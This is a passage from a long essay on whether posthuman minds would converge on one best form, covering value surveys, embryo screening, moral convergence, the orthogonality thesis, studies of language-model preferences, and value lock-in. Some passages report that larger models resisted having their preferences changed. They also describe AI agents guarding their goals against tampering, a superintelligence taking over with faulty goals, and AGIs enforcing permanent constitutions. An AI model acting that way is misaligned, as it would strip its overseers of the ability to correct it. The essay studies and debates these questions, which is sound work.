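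Another study asked about whole lives instead of traits. According to Scientific American, Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues had people in nine countries choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one, full of varied and unusual experiences that need not be pleasant. In each country, 50% to 70% chose the happy life and 14% to 39% chose the meaningful one. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life* reports that 7% to 17% chose the rich life, and that the study included countries as different as Norway, Japan, India and Angola. The researchers surveyed 3,728 people, according to Guideposts' *What Is Happiness to You?*.

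The happy life was therefore the most popular choice in every country. This is weaker evidence for convergence than it might seem, because in a country where 60% chose happiness, 28% meaning and 12% richness, two people picked at random would make the same choice only about 45% of the time. When Oishi's team asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans to imagine undoing their greatest regret, 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans thought their lives would have been psychologically richer. So some people may care about richness without putting it first when forced to choose.

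We can't infer much from either result about which posthuman forms people would want. Two people who both chose happiness might want very different minds and bodies, since one could be happiest alone with a telescope and the other in a crowd. Someone seeking meaning and someone seeking adventure could both want a body that never ages.

### From embryos to posthumans

Parents' actual choices might be better evidence than surveys, and new tests give some parents more to choose from. Older embryo tests mostly looked for serious genetic disorders. Polygenic screening combines the small effects of many genes to estimate an embryo's chances of developing common diseases or other traits. The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* found that supporters of screening often appeal to procreative beneficence, and that some of them understand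 the "best" embryo as the one most likely to avoid disease or unwanted traits. In one study it cites, people who had used older embryo tests asked what the difference between the "best" and "worst" embryos would be, and how parents would feel if the best one didn't lead to a pregnancy.

For now, choosing embryos by genetic score can barely reduce variety among children, even if all parents want the same thing. If one couple's possible embryos would differ in adult IQ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the score has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, picking the highest-scoring of five embryos would raise the child's expected IQ by about 3.5 points. The standard deviation among children chosen this way would still be about 9.7, because the score would miss most of the differences between the embryos. Children of different couples would differ further because their parents do.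 Sparrow's prediction of near-identical children would require much better tests, or parents willing to implant anybody's embryo. Until then, variety among children is not evidence that parents want different things.

When parents do choose the same traits, the reason may be prejudice. Sparrow points out that a child's prospects depend partly on how other people will treat it. In a sexist society, parents who considered only their child's welfare would have reason to choose a boy, and existing methods such as sperm sorting already let them do so. If they could also select skin colour and sexual orientation, they would have reason to choose whatever the dominant group favoured. Savulescu answers that we should change unjust societies instead of changing children to suit them. Sparrow replies that this sacrifices the individual child's welfare to a social goal, and that changing genes will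 often be easier than ending racism. Whichever of them is right about what parents should do, parents who chose boys for this reason would be responding to how their society treats girls, so their agreement wouldn't show that being male is better.

Posthumans would also choose under different conditions. A parent makes one choice for somebody else, and the child cannot undo it. A being that could change its own form might experiment, and change back if it disliked the result. Caution may lead parents to choose familiar, widely admired traits, while a person experimenting on herself is freer to make eccentric choices. On the other hand, a design that worked well for one posthuman might be easy for all the others to copy, whereas parents cannot copy a character into an embryo.

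Researchers could separate some of these influences now. They could ask people what IQ they would want if everybody else had the same one, which would remove the wish to be ahead. They could also ask the same people to choose for themselves, for a child and for a stranger, and see whether the answers became more alike. Surveys repeated as discrimination declined would show which preferences declined with it. If reversible enhancements became available, the most informative experiment would be to have volunteers try several very different conditions for a year each and then choose one to keep. If their choices became more alike with experience, ignorance probably explained much of the earlier variety. If they didn't, it would be harder to argue that people differ only because they don't know what they are missing.

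## Would wiser minds come to share the same values?

Volunteers who tried several forms for a year each would still be judging them with human minds. Posthumans could reflect for far longer, with better information and fewer mistakes, and might come to agree about what is worth wanting. If they all preferred the same form, that would be some evidence for the one-best view, but they might instead agree that many forms are equally good. If they kept disagreeing, a defender of the one-best view would have to say that some very wise minds were wrong.

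### Why wiser minds might agree

Many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could end their dispute without changing what either ultimately cares about. Other disputes rest on errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues against expecting full agreement but accepts that advanced AI could correct many errors of fact and reasoning. It also quotes Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be badly suited to philosophy, so that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, better minds might settle questions that we have failed to settle for centuries.

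Past moral change also seems to have had a direction. The World Values Survey covers people's beliefs and priorities in many countries. According to Forethought's summary of its findings, societies that industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work tend to shift from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago.

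But societies can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Suppose one country scores 40 for self-expression and gains 10 points a decade, while another scores 30 and gains 5. After two decades they score 60 and 40, so the gap has doubled.

Moral realists have a further reason to expect agreement. If there are moral truths, and better minds are better at finding truths, then minds that start with different opinions should end up with similar ones, as mathematicians usually do. Most philosophers in the 2020 poll were realists, but two respondents picked at random would be on the same side only about 45% of the time. People who have thought about moral questions more than almost anyone still disagree about whether those questions have answers. However, each has had only a few decades to think, and a poll from a single year can't show whether their disagreement is shrinking.

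### How deep does present agreement go?

Rival theories of wellbeing mostly agree in ordinary life because health and money improve wellbeing under all of them. Forethought thinks wider moral agreement may likewise be mostly about means. For example, two groups might each rank the improvements they want, with both putting cures for easily treated diseases first and an end to extreme poverty second. Their rankings might match for a very long way, then diverge where the best future for one group rules out the best future for the other.

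Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after a long campaign by the United States government against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that the Church should give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries abolished slavery partly because Britain pushed them to. A belief that began under pressure can still be correct, but its popularity is weak evidence of what people would have concluded if they had thought freely.

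Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several explanations for the spread of liberal values that would give no reason to expect the trend to continue. The spread may have been a historical accident. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Liberal values may suit economies that depend on educated workers, and could lose that advantage once machines do the work. Or countries may have grown more alike because that made trade easier and war less likely. We also judge the change by modern values, so we naturally see it as progress.

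These points undermine the idea that past change shows humanity getting closer to moral truth. They do less to undermine the simpler prediction that minds will eventually agree, because trade and social pressure might also make posthumans alike, in which case wisdom would have little to do with their agreement.

The record of progress also looks mixed from some moral viewpoints. Total utilitarians think the world is better when it contains more happy lives. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had gone on having at least four children each. A total utilitarian might regret that those extra people were never born. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

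Much of the progress that occurred depended on mistreated people organising and protesting. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who are never born. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain, like Tam, who wants only to tidy a room. Society would therefore need another way to notice mistakes about which beings to create.

### Short walks and long ones

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart will be only about 1.7 metres apart after walking ten metres, but 17 miles apart after walking a hundred miles. People may agree now only because humanity has done little moral reflection so far. Beings who can redesign themselves could diverge even faster. Some might stay human while others upload their minds, and each might rely on an AI adviser with different training and a different personality.

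This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If we treat a moral view as a position on a line, and each round of reflection moves it one step left or right at random, two people who started together will typically be about 141 steps apart after 10,000 rounds. But if each round also removes 1% of the distance between each person's view and the same fixed point, such as the moral truth, the typical gap levels off at about 10 steps, even for people who started 1,000 steps apart. Long reflection can therefore lead to either agreement or disagreement, depending on whether something pulls people's views toward the same point.

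Evidence and logic tend to bring different minds to the same factual beliefs, but it is harder to say what could do the same for basic values. One candidate is experience. Perhaps some experiences are good in a way that a mind can detect directly, so that anyone who has them is inclined to believe they are good. Very different minds might then come to value the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident of it. It would also work only for minds that could have those experiences. A bat might be unable to find out what human life is like without ceasing to be a bat, and the best experiences might be closed to us in the same way.

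Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common view that humans will end up agreeing with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences seem too vague to pick out one precise kind of future, so if all humans did arrive at the same one, the cause would probably be something in the world that also affected other minds. This argument assumes that only a very narrow range of forms is nearly as good as the best. If the range is wide, shared human preferences might be precise enough to bring people to agree on everything that matters much.

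### Knowing what is good and wanting it

A mind might discover the moral truth and not care. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that such an AI would, by definition, be far better than us at ethical reasoning too, so it would see that its goal was poor and change it.

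Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI would need some standard for judging its goal, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, caring about something else is nearly always a mistake. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal, because that leads to more paperclips.

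Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon would fail if moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them made the agent act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If each part had a 60% chance of being true and the three were independent, the combination would have about a 22% chance. Häggström is sceptical of it but admits that the reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent mind could keep a goal like making paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

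Forethought describes the same gap between belief and action in people. Philosophers called internalists think anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. If they are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would move them to make sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists deny this link, so on their view people could learn the truth and carry on as before. For example, someone might still buy their partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after centuries of reflection, they would see no justification for favouring their partner over a stranger.

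In a very rich society, most spending might go to the common good even if people were only slightly altruistic. Suppose a person gets ln *s* units of satisfaction from spending *s* on herself and *a*/100,000 units from spending *a* on the common good. She would spend the first 100,000 on herself. Beyond that, she would get more satisfaction from giving money away, so she would give away 90% of a fortune of one million and 99.99% of a fortune of one billion.

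This model's weakness is assuming that selfish wants run out. Someone who collected galaxies would always want more. Current giving is not encouraging either. By Forethought's figures, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, though some may intend to give more later. A person who gave nearly everything to a mistaken cause would also fit the model.

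Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing. That writing mixes people's knowledge with their values, so a model absorbs both. A model given the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with a word like "wrong". Heylighen adds that a model asked to design a better paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

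Even if this is right about language models, it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about all possible minds and not only those that get their values from their teachers. Such a model's agreement with humans also wouldn't be independent evidence of moral truth, because the model would have learned its values from them, as children often do from their parents.

### If there are no moral truths

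On the simplest antirealist view, an outcome is better for me to bring about if I prefer it. But people's preferences conflict, since each of us cares more about our own hunger than about a stranger's, so no shared set of values could match everyone's present preferences. A more sophisticated antirealist appeals to what people would prefer after idealised reflection. Carlsmith questions whether such reflection would give even one person a single answer, and there is more reason to doubt that it would give two people the same one.

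Forethought argues that ethics has too many "free parameters", meaning questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. People who value things besides pleasure must also decide how to weigh them against each other, and how quickly more of a good thing stops adding value. Reflection has its own free parameters, such as how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions like these, they would agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time.

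The answers are unlikely to be independent. Someone who prefers the simpler theory on one question will probably prefer it on others, so full agreement would occur more than 12% of the time. The same difference in values can also be nearly harmless or serious, depending on the shape of the frontier between understanding and companionship. If one person gives understanding a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, they choose somewhat different designs on the outward curve, and each rates the other's choice at 92% of the best. On the inward curve, they choose opposite specialists, and each rates the other's choice at only 67%.

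### Several places to stop

Häggström, following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, pictures a mind's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the mind reflects. A convergence point is a goal at which this movement could stop. According to Häggström, the orthogonality thesis implies that nearly every goal is a convergence point, while the Tall Order implies that there is only one. There might also be none, if goals kept changing forever, or several, in which case a mind's final goal would depend on its initial one.

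*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the last possibility with an old dispute between the Confucian philosophers Mencius, who held that humans are good by nature, and Xunzi, who held that they are bad. Confucians believed in following the rites, traditional rules of conduct meant to improve people. The essay treats human nature and the rites as two connected questions and argues that only two combinations of answers are stable. It labels one of these "Taoist", though real Taoism is more complicated.

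| | People should follow the rites | People should ignore the rites |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans are good by nature** | Unstable, because good people would not need correcting | Stable (the "Taoist" view) |
| **Humans are bad by nature** | Stable (the Confucian view) | Unstable, because nothing could make people better |

A superintelligent Taoist and a superintelligent Confucian might each examine their own view carefully and keep it. Someone who prizes self-expression would probably end up with the Taoist view, and someone who prizes perfection with the Confucian one.

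The combination in the top left corner of the table may in fact be stable, because a person can be kind by nature and still benefit from learning manners. How people behave without the rites is also partly a factual question, which better evidence might settle. A stronger example in the essay is the dispute between people who think that only an empty universe is free enough of suffering and people who think that the joys of life outweigh its sorrows. Both views are consistent, and it is hard to see what fact would change either side's mind.

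If reflection can lead to several end points, people who start with similar values can finish with very different ones. Suppose reflection gradually strengthens whichever of understanding and companionship a person already values more. Someone who starts with 51% or 90% of the weight on understanding ends up caring only about understanding, while someone who starts with 49% ends up caring only about companionship. The essay gives no evidence for its guess that humanity is now near such a dividing line.

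Facts would probably rule out some end points. The essay mentions that the Chinese government has advised Cuba's to adopt market reforms, as an example of practical experience overriding ideology. But one reader of the essay doubts that minds would reach any end point while they are free to change their own motives, since they might always find something new to want.

Häggström also notes in passing that an objectively true morality might leave some choices open, so there could be several end points even if the Tall Order is true. If the choice of posthuman form were one of these open choices, minds that shared the same values would agree that many forms are equally good.

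### Do AI models grow more alike?

AI models let researchers observe how apparent values change as ability increases. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 language models by having them choose the outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, fitted a utility score to each outcome for each model, and measured how similar the models' scores were. The better two models did on a standard test of knowledge, the more similar their utility scores tended to be.

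Few people would endorse some of these shared preferences. GPT-4o, for example, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which counts against Heylighen's claim that models give ethical answers by default. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, much as Häggström would expect of an agent that judges new goals by its present ones. But Mazeika and colleagues could retrain a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which suggests that a model's preferences depend heavily on its training, however capable it is.

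Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar question whether such scores reflect real values in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sets and had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, the models passed this test in 59.5% of cases, and larger models didn't reliably do better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3% of the time.

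The test is very strict. A model failed if it chose one version 50% of the time and the next, better version 48% of the time, even if the rate rose steadily otherwise. For most models, the rate did rise overall. Ajayi and colleagues also measured consistency within each model, so their results don't contradict the finding that models resemble one another. But the results make it harder to say what the models have in common, which might be quirks in how they answer such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly in return for better essays and translations, and concluded that coherent stated preferences are not evidence of what motivates a model elsewhere.

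Studies of moral dilemmas are also hard to interpret. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models vary less in how they perform on such dilemmas, which may mean that they are converging on shared values or only that they are becoming more predictable. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment and again found that models that reason before answering choose the utilitarian option more often than GPT-4o does. This is weak evidence that reflection moves minds in one direction, because a single measurement is a poor guide to a model's lasting values. GPT-4o's own rate fell from 30% to 14% when the experimenter put the same question to it nine days later.

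### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how similar different models' writing is. They gave 25 models 100 requests that had no single right answer, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They then converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

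Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 70% to 72%. Some convergence remained after allowing for this. Pairs of responses in the original study were two to three times as likely to be more than 80% similar as pairs that expressed different ideas. But people have also been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, and the original study had no human responses for comparison.

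Studies that include people suggest that models are more alike than we are. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found in 2025 that models' responses were much less varied than humans'. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports one-word answers from 105 models in categories such as trees, where 95% of answers were "oak". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. The most conformist models were large companies' assistants with heavy further training after their initial training on text.

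As language models become more capable, they may agree more with each other but no more with people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that models picked out in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On a scale where higher means more agreement, two models from 2024 scored 0.056 with each other, and two from 2026 scored 0.178. Two leading models from rival companies scored 0.203, about five times as much as two human readers. Yet no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Choosing passages is not a moral judgement, but these results show that we can't take growing agreement among capable minds as a sign that they are all finding the right answer.

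### What shared training data can explain

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences grow alike because the models learn from overlapping text. This could happen without any moral discovery. Suppose a model's rating of an outcome equals the average opinion in its training text plus a random error of its own. If the errors vary as much as the opinions do, the correlation between two models' ratings is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If larger models learn the text so well that the variance of their errors falls to a tenth of that, the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The correlation would rise just as much if the text were full of prejudice.

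Because they share training, the 23 models also can't be counted as 23 independent cases. Companies often train their assistants towards similar standards of helpfulness and politeness, and some models may learn from text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention this last possibility but could not establish the cause of the similarity they found, because companies keep training details secret. Posthumans who grew up in one culture, or who used the same few AI advisers, might agree for similar reasons.

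### Starting minds in different places

Researchers could run a better experiment by training copies of a model to hold opposed values, letting each copy reflect for a long time and revise its own views, and seeing whether their values converged. If they did, the copies might only be returning to values in the text they had all learned from. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with models trained on separate bodies of text, some written to favour unusual values. If every model still reached the same values, shared data would be a poor explanation. The orthogonality thesis would gain support, at least for minds of that kind, if each model instead kept the values it was given.

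Researchers could also bring together people from very different cultures, give them the same facts, and record which disagreements remain after years of discussion. Participants would need to answer privately, so that researchers don't mistake politeness for agreement.

Short studies of either kind could easily mislead. In the walking model, two people who started together would typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 rounds of reflection with no pull, and about 9 steps apart with one. A small study might miss that difference. After 10,000 rounds, the difference would be obvious, with gaps of 141 steps without a pull and 10 with one.

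## How a civilisation could settle permanently on a worse form

Long reflection could help only minds that still had the power to change when they finished reflecting. A civilisation might lose that power much earlier. It could adopt a form that seemed better than every alternative it had considered, and then lose the ability or the wish to look further.

### Stuck on the lower peak

Suppose that engineers arrange eleven designs for a mind in a row, so that each differs only slightly from its neighbours.

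| Design | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

A being with design 0 changes one step at a time, and only when the next design is better by its present standards. It moves to design 1 and then to design 2, where it stops, because designs 1 and 3 are both worse. Design 2 is a local optimum, which means that every small change makes it worse, although a more distant design is better. Design 9 is the best, but to reach it the being would have to pass through four designs worse than design 2. If it had started at design 5 and always moved to the better neighbour, it would have reached design 9.

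Mira's operations led her to a life her original self would have rejected, because each one changed her standards. The being in this example keeps the same standards and judges every step correctly, but it still gets stuck with a worse form.

A long-lived being that knew about design 9 would have good reason to cross the valley. If it spent a year at each design on the way, it would lose 10 units over the four bad years compared with staying at design 2, but it would be ahead after eight years and gain 4 units a year from then on.

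A civilisation might stay with a worse form because it doesn't know a better one exists. There may be too many designs to check. If a mind has 100 features that can each be on or off, 100 other designs differ from it in one feature, and about 75 million differ in exactly five. Even if the civilisation knows of a better form, the designs in between may be worse than the one it has. If each step takes a generation, the people who live with those worse designs will be dead before anybody reaches the better one. But picturing the designs in a single row may make escape look harder than it is. Real minds differ in many features at once, so there may be a way to reach the better form without passing through worse ones.

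### One flask in twelve

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order and accidents of earlier steps. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains when to expect this. If a fitness landscape has one peak, natural selection will eventually bring every population to it. If it has several, the outcome depends more on where a population starts and which mutations come first.

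The biologist Richard Lenski has been watching this process since 1988, when he started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, his laboratory dilutes each culture a hundredfold in fresh medium (Taylor, *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*). The medium contains a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, a mutant in one flask began to use the citrate. By 33,000 generations, its descendants used citrate very well and dominated their population, which grew several times larger. According to IFLScience, the experiment has now run for 80,000 generations, and none of the other eleven populations has done the same.

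Lenski's team later restarted evolution from bacteria saved from earlier stages. No sample from before 20,000 generations evolved citrate use, and samples from close to the original event did so most often. To find out why, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the first citrate mutation into bacteria from different points in that population's history. In the original ancestor it seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, but that was close to the smallest difference they could measure. Early citrate users would have lost out to rivals whose mutations brought larger gains on glucose.

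Some of those gains then made the citrate mutation harmful. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 later strains that Leon and colleagues tested, and by more than 20% in five of them. Further mutations made it mildly helpful again. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, this was partly because the bacteria had adapted to feed on acetate, which other cells excrete. By then big improvements in growth on glucose had become rare, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to evolve better citrate use.

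A civilisation could make the same kind of mistake. It might keep making minds better at work in ways that made deep friendship harder to add later.

Some researchers dispute that the citrate result shows the influence of history. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, report that they obtained citrate users in 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food. When they kept Lenski's mixture but moved the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared in one or two weeks. They used a different strain of *E. coli*, and they point out that Lenski's strain has a broken gene that it had to work around. Lenski and others answer that we can learn little from these results about what happened in the twelve flasks.

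Both sides could be right, since a step can be very unlikely under one routine and easy under another. Minnich and Hovde's result is encouraging for designers, who could look directly for a better form instead of waiting for a chain of small improvements to produce it. But Minnich and Hovde knew what they were looking for, and nobody knows what to look for in a posthuman form.

The other results from the flasks suggest that different evolutionary paths often lead to similar levels of fitness. After 50,000 generations, a typical population had gained about 70% in fitness, while a typical pair of populations differed by only a few per cent, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and less so among lineages with long separate histories. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur,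 both dig grubs out of dead wood, but they inherited different anatomy, so woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers. If posthuman forms were like that, accidents of history would decide which form a civilisation reached but would make little difference to how good that form was.

### Shrieks

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. One of his four categories is the shriek, in which some form of posthumanity arises but realises only an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He distinguishes shrieks from whimpers, in which the things we value disappear gradually, for instance through competition.

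Bostrom gives three examples. In one, an uploaded mind improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, the upload could become vastly more powerful than everyone else, stop others from uploading, and shape the posthuman world to suit its selfish preferences. In another, a superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals that its programmers gave it. In the last, an intolerant world government, perhaps acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, makes itself secure and allows only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain.

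Bostrom admits that we cannot tell which futures are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, though he thinks these three would qualify on most reasonable views. He adds that if a large part of what is desirable is for people alive today to become posthuman, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He leaves open whether to define "desirable" that way.

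In all three main examples, one mind or a small group imposes its choice on everyone else. The definition also covers a civilisation that reaches an equally narrow result by free agreement or fashion, even if its members are delighted with it.

### Goals that machines could preserve

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, describes several ways in which choices made this century could have effects that last as long as civilisation does. It builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Under their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. A society can therefore keep changing after lock-in, but only within a much smaller range of possibilities.

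In Forethought's main mechanism, a power strong enough to rule the world writes a constitution, trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and puts the police and armed forces under that AGI's control. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. Forethought compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If the constitution limited which kinds of mind people may create, that limit could last indefinitely.

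Copying would make accidental loss very unlikely, but it would preserve any flaw in the original as reliably as everything else. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, each has a 1% chance of losing it in any century, and the surviving sites replace whatever the others lose. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10²⁰.

An AI might also protect its goals without anyone telling it to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the usual reasoning, which is that a rational agent that wants paperclips will, by default, want to stop people from tampering with that goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that keeping a goal may help an agent achieve it, but that agents won't necessarily do whatever keeps the goal in place, because they have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at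 the expense of the others. Heylighen similarly argues that intelligent agents have to be flexible, and notes that language models' answers seem to imply different values in different contexts.

These are good objections to a prediction about what AIs would do if left to themselves. They are weaker against the constitution, because the people writing it would be trying to build an agent with one fixed goal and would keep checking it. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that this would work either. He says that software can last forever in principle but degrades in practice, and that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person but often change their values.

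Reloading the original is meant to prevent that, but the original's knowledge would be out of date. Ten thousand years later, a rule that protects "persons" might have to cover kinds of mind that its drafters never imagined. An AGI that had learned nothing since could apply the rule badly, and one that had learned a great deal might interpret it in a way the drafters would have hated. The drafters could include a procedure for revising the constitution, but then they would be locking in how decisions are made and leaving the form open.

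### Rulers and citizens who do not age

Death has always limited how long anybody's values could dominate. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer biological lives would have a similar but milder effect. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop in a population that never aged.

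Hanson answers that immortality is not enough, because people change their minds during their lives and immortal beings could go on competing with one another. A thousand copies of Stalin might well become rivals, since each would have his attitude to rivals.

Values would be more stable if people could edit them. Forethought gives the example of a zealot who chooses to be so certain of his religion that no evidence could change his mind. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they would never hold a view their community detests. People could also make a preference self-reinforcing, for example by choosing to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire. If Mira had made her preferences permanent after her third operation, she could never have returned to companionship, however much she later learned about it. Edits like these would matter most if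 the people who made them then held power for a very long time.

Designers could also give each new generation the values of the last. Citizens would approve of their rulers because they had been designed to, so the rulers would not need to watch them or force them to obey. Forethought points out that this could happen without a dictator, if ordinary parents or companies gave new minds the moral views of the day. The result is less certain in that case, because many parents want their children to think for themselves, and a few who designed for curiosity could keep other views alive.

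### Governments without rivals

Most regimes end because outsiders defeat them, subjects rebel or something unexpected upsets their plans. Forethought argues that a world government, or one country far stronger than the rest, might remove these causes. It would have no serious outside enemies. Advanced AI could forecast floods, diseases and rebellions in time to prevent them. Once inventors had discovered nearly everything, new technology would stop disrupting society.

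A government need not have all this from the start. If it is secure for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would cover 10,230 years. If the risk of falling stays at 10% per stage, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. The risk per stage therefore has to shrink quickly, even if each period of security is longer than the last.

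Forethought argues that a civilisation could settle permanently on a worse form despite constant upheaval in the past, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in a slot. It adds that rulers have often tried to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect was gone by 1350. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot all purged their opponents. But these rulers tried to control the future more often than they succeeded. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and Pol Pot's less than four.

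The destruction of the Cathars is the more worrying precedent for posthuman forms, because destroying an alternative is easier than preserving a regime. A government that erased every mind of a particular kind, and the plans for making more, could do permanent damage even if it fell a century later.

Hanson doubts that any one power will take over the world. He adds that even one that did would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. This offers little reassurance to anyone who cares what happens before then. He also warns, more convincingly, that a central body strong enough to stop competition from permanently fixing our values might fix them itself, and sooner.

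### Dividing up space

Values could persist even if no one ruled everyone. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can keep them. Forethought considers several ways of dividing them. First come, first served would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. A fairer scheme could still rest on a moral mistake. Later trades and gifts would change who owned what, but the final division would depend heavily on the first.

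The first division could come soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. Forethought estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and wait for instructions.

Forethought concedes that defenders' past advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until somebody found a way to overcome them. An advantage that lasted until there was nothing left to invent might be permanent, but nobody can check in advance whether one will last that long. Ownership is also less binding than the other mechanisms, because the owner of a galaxy can change her mind about what should live there, unless she has edited her values or written them into an AGI. If a thousand groups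 with different tastes each held a secure share, the division would help to preserve variety.

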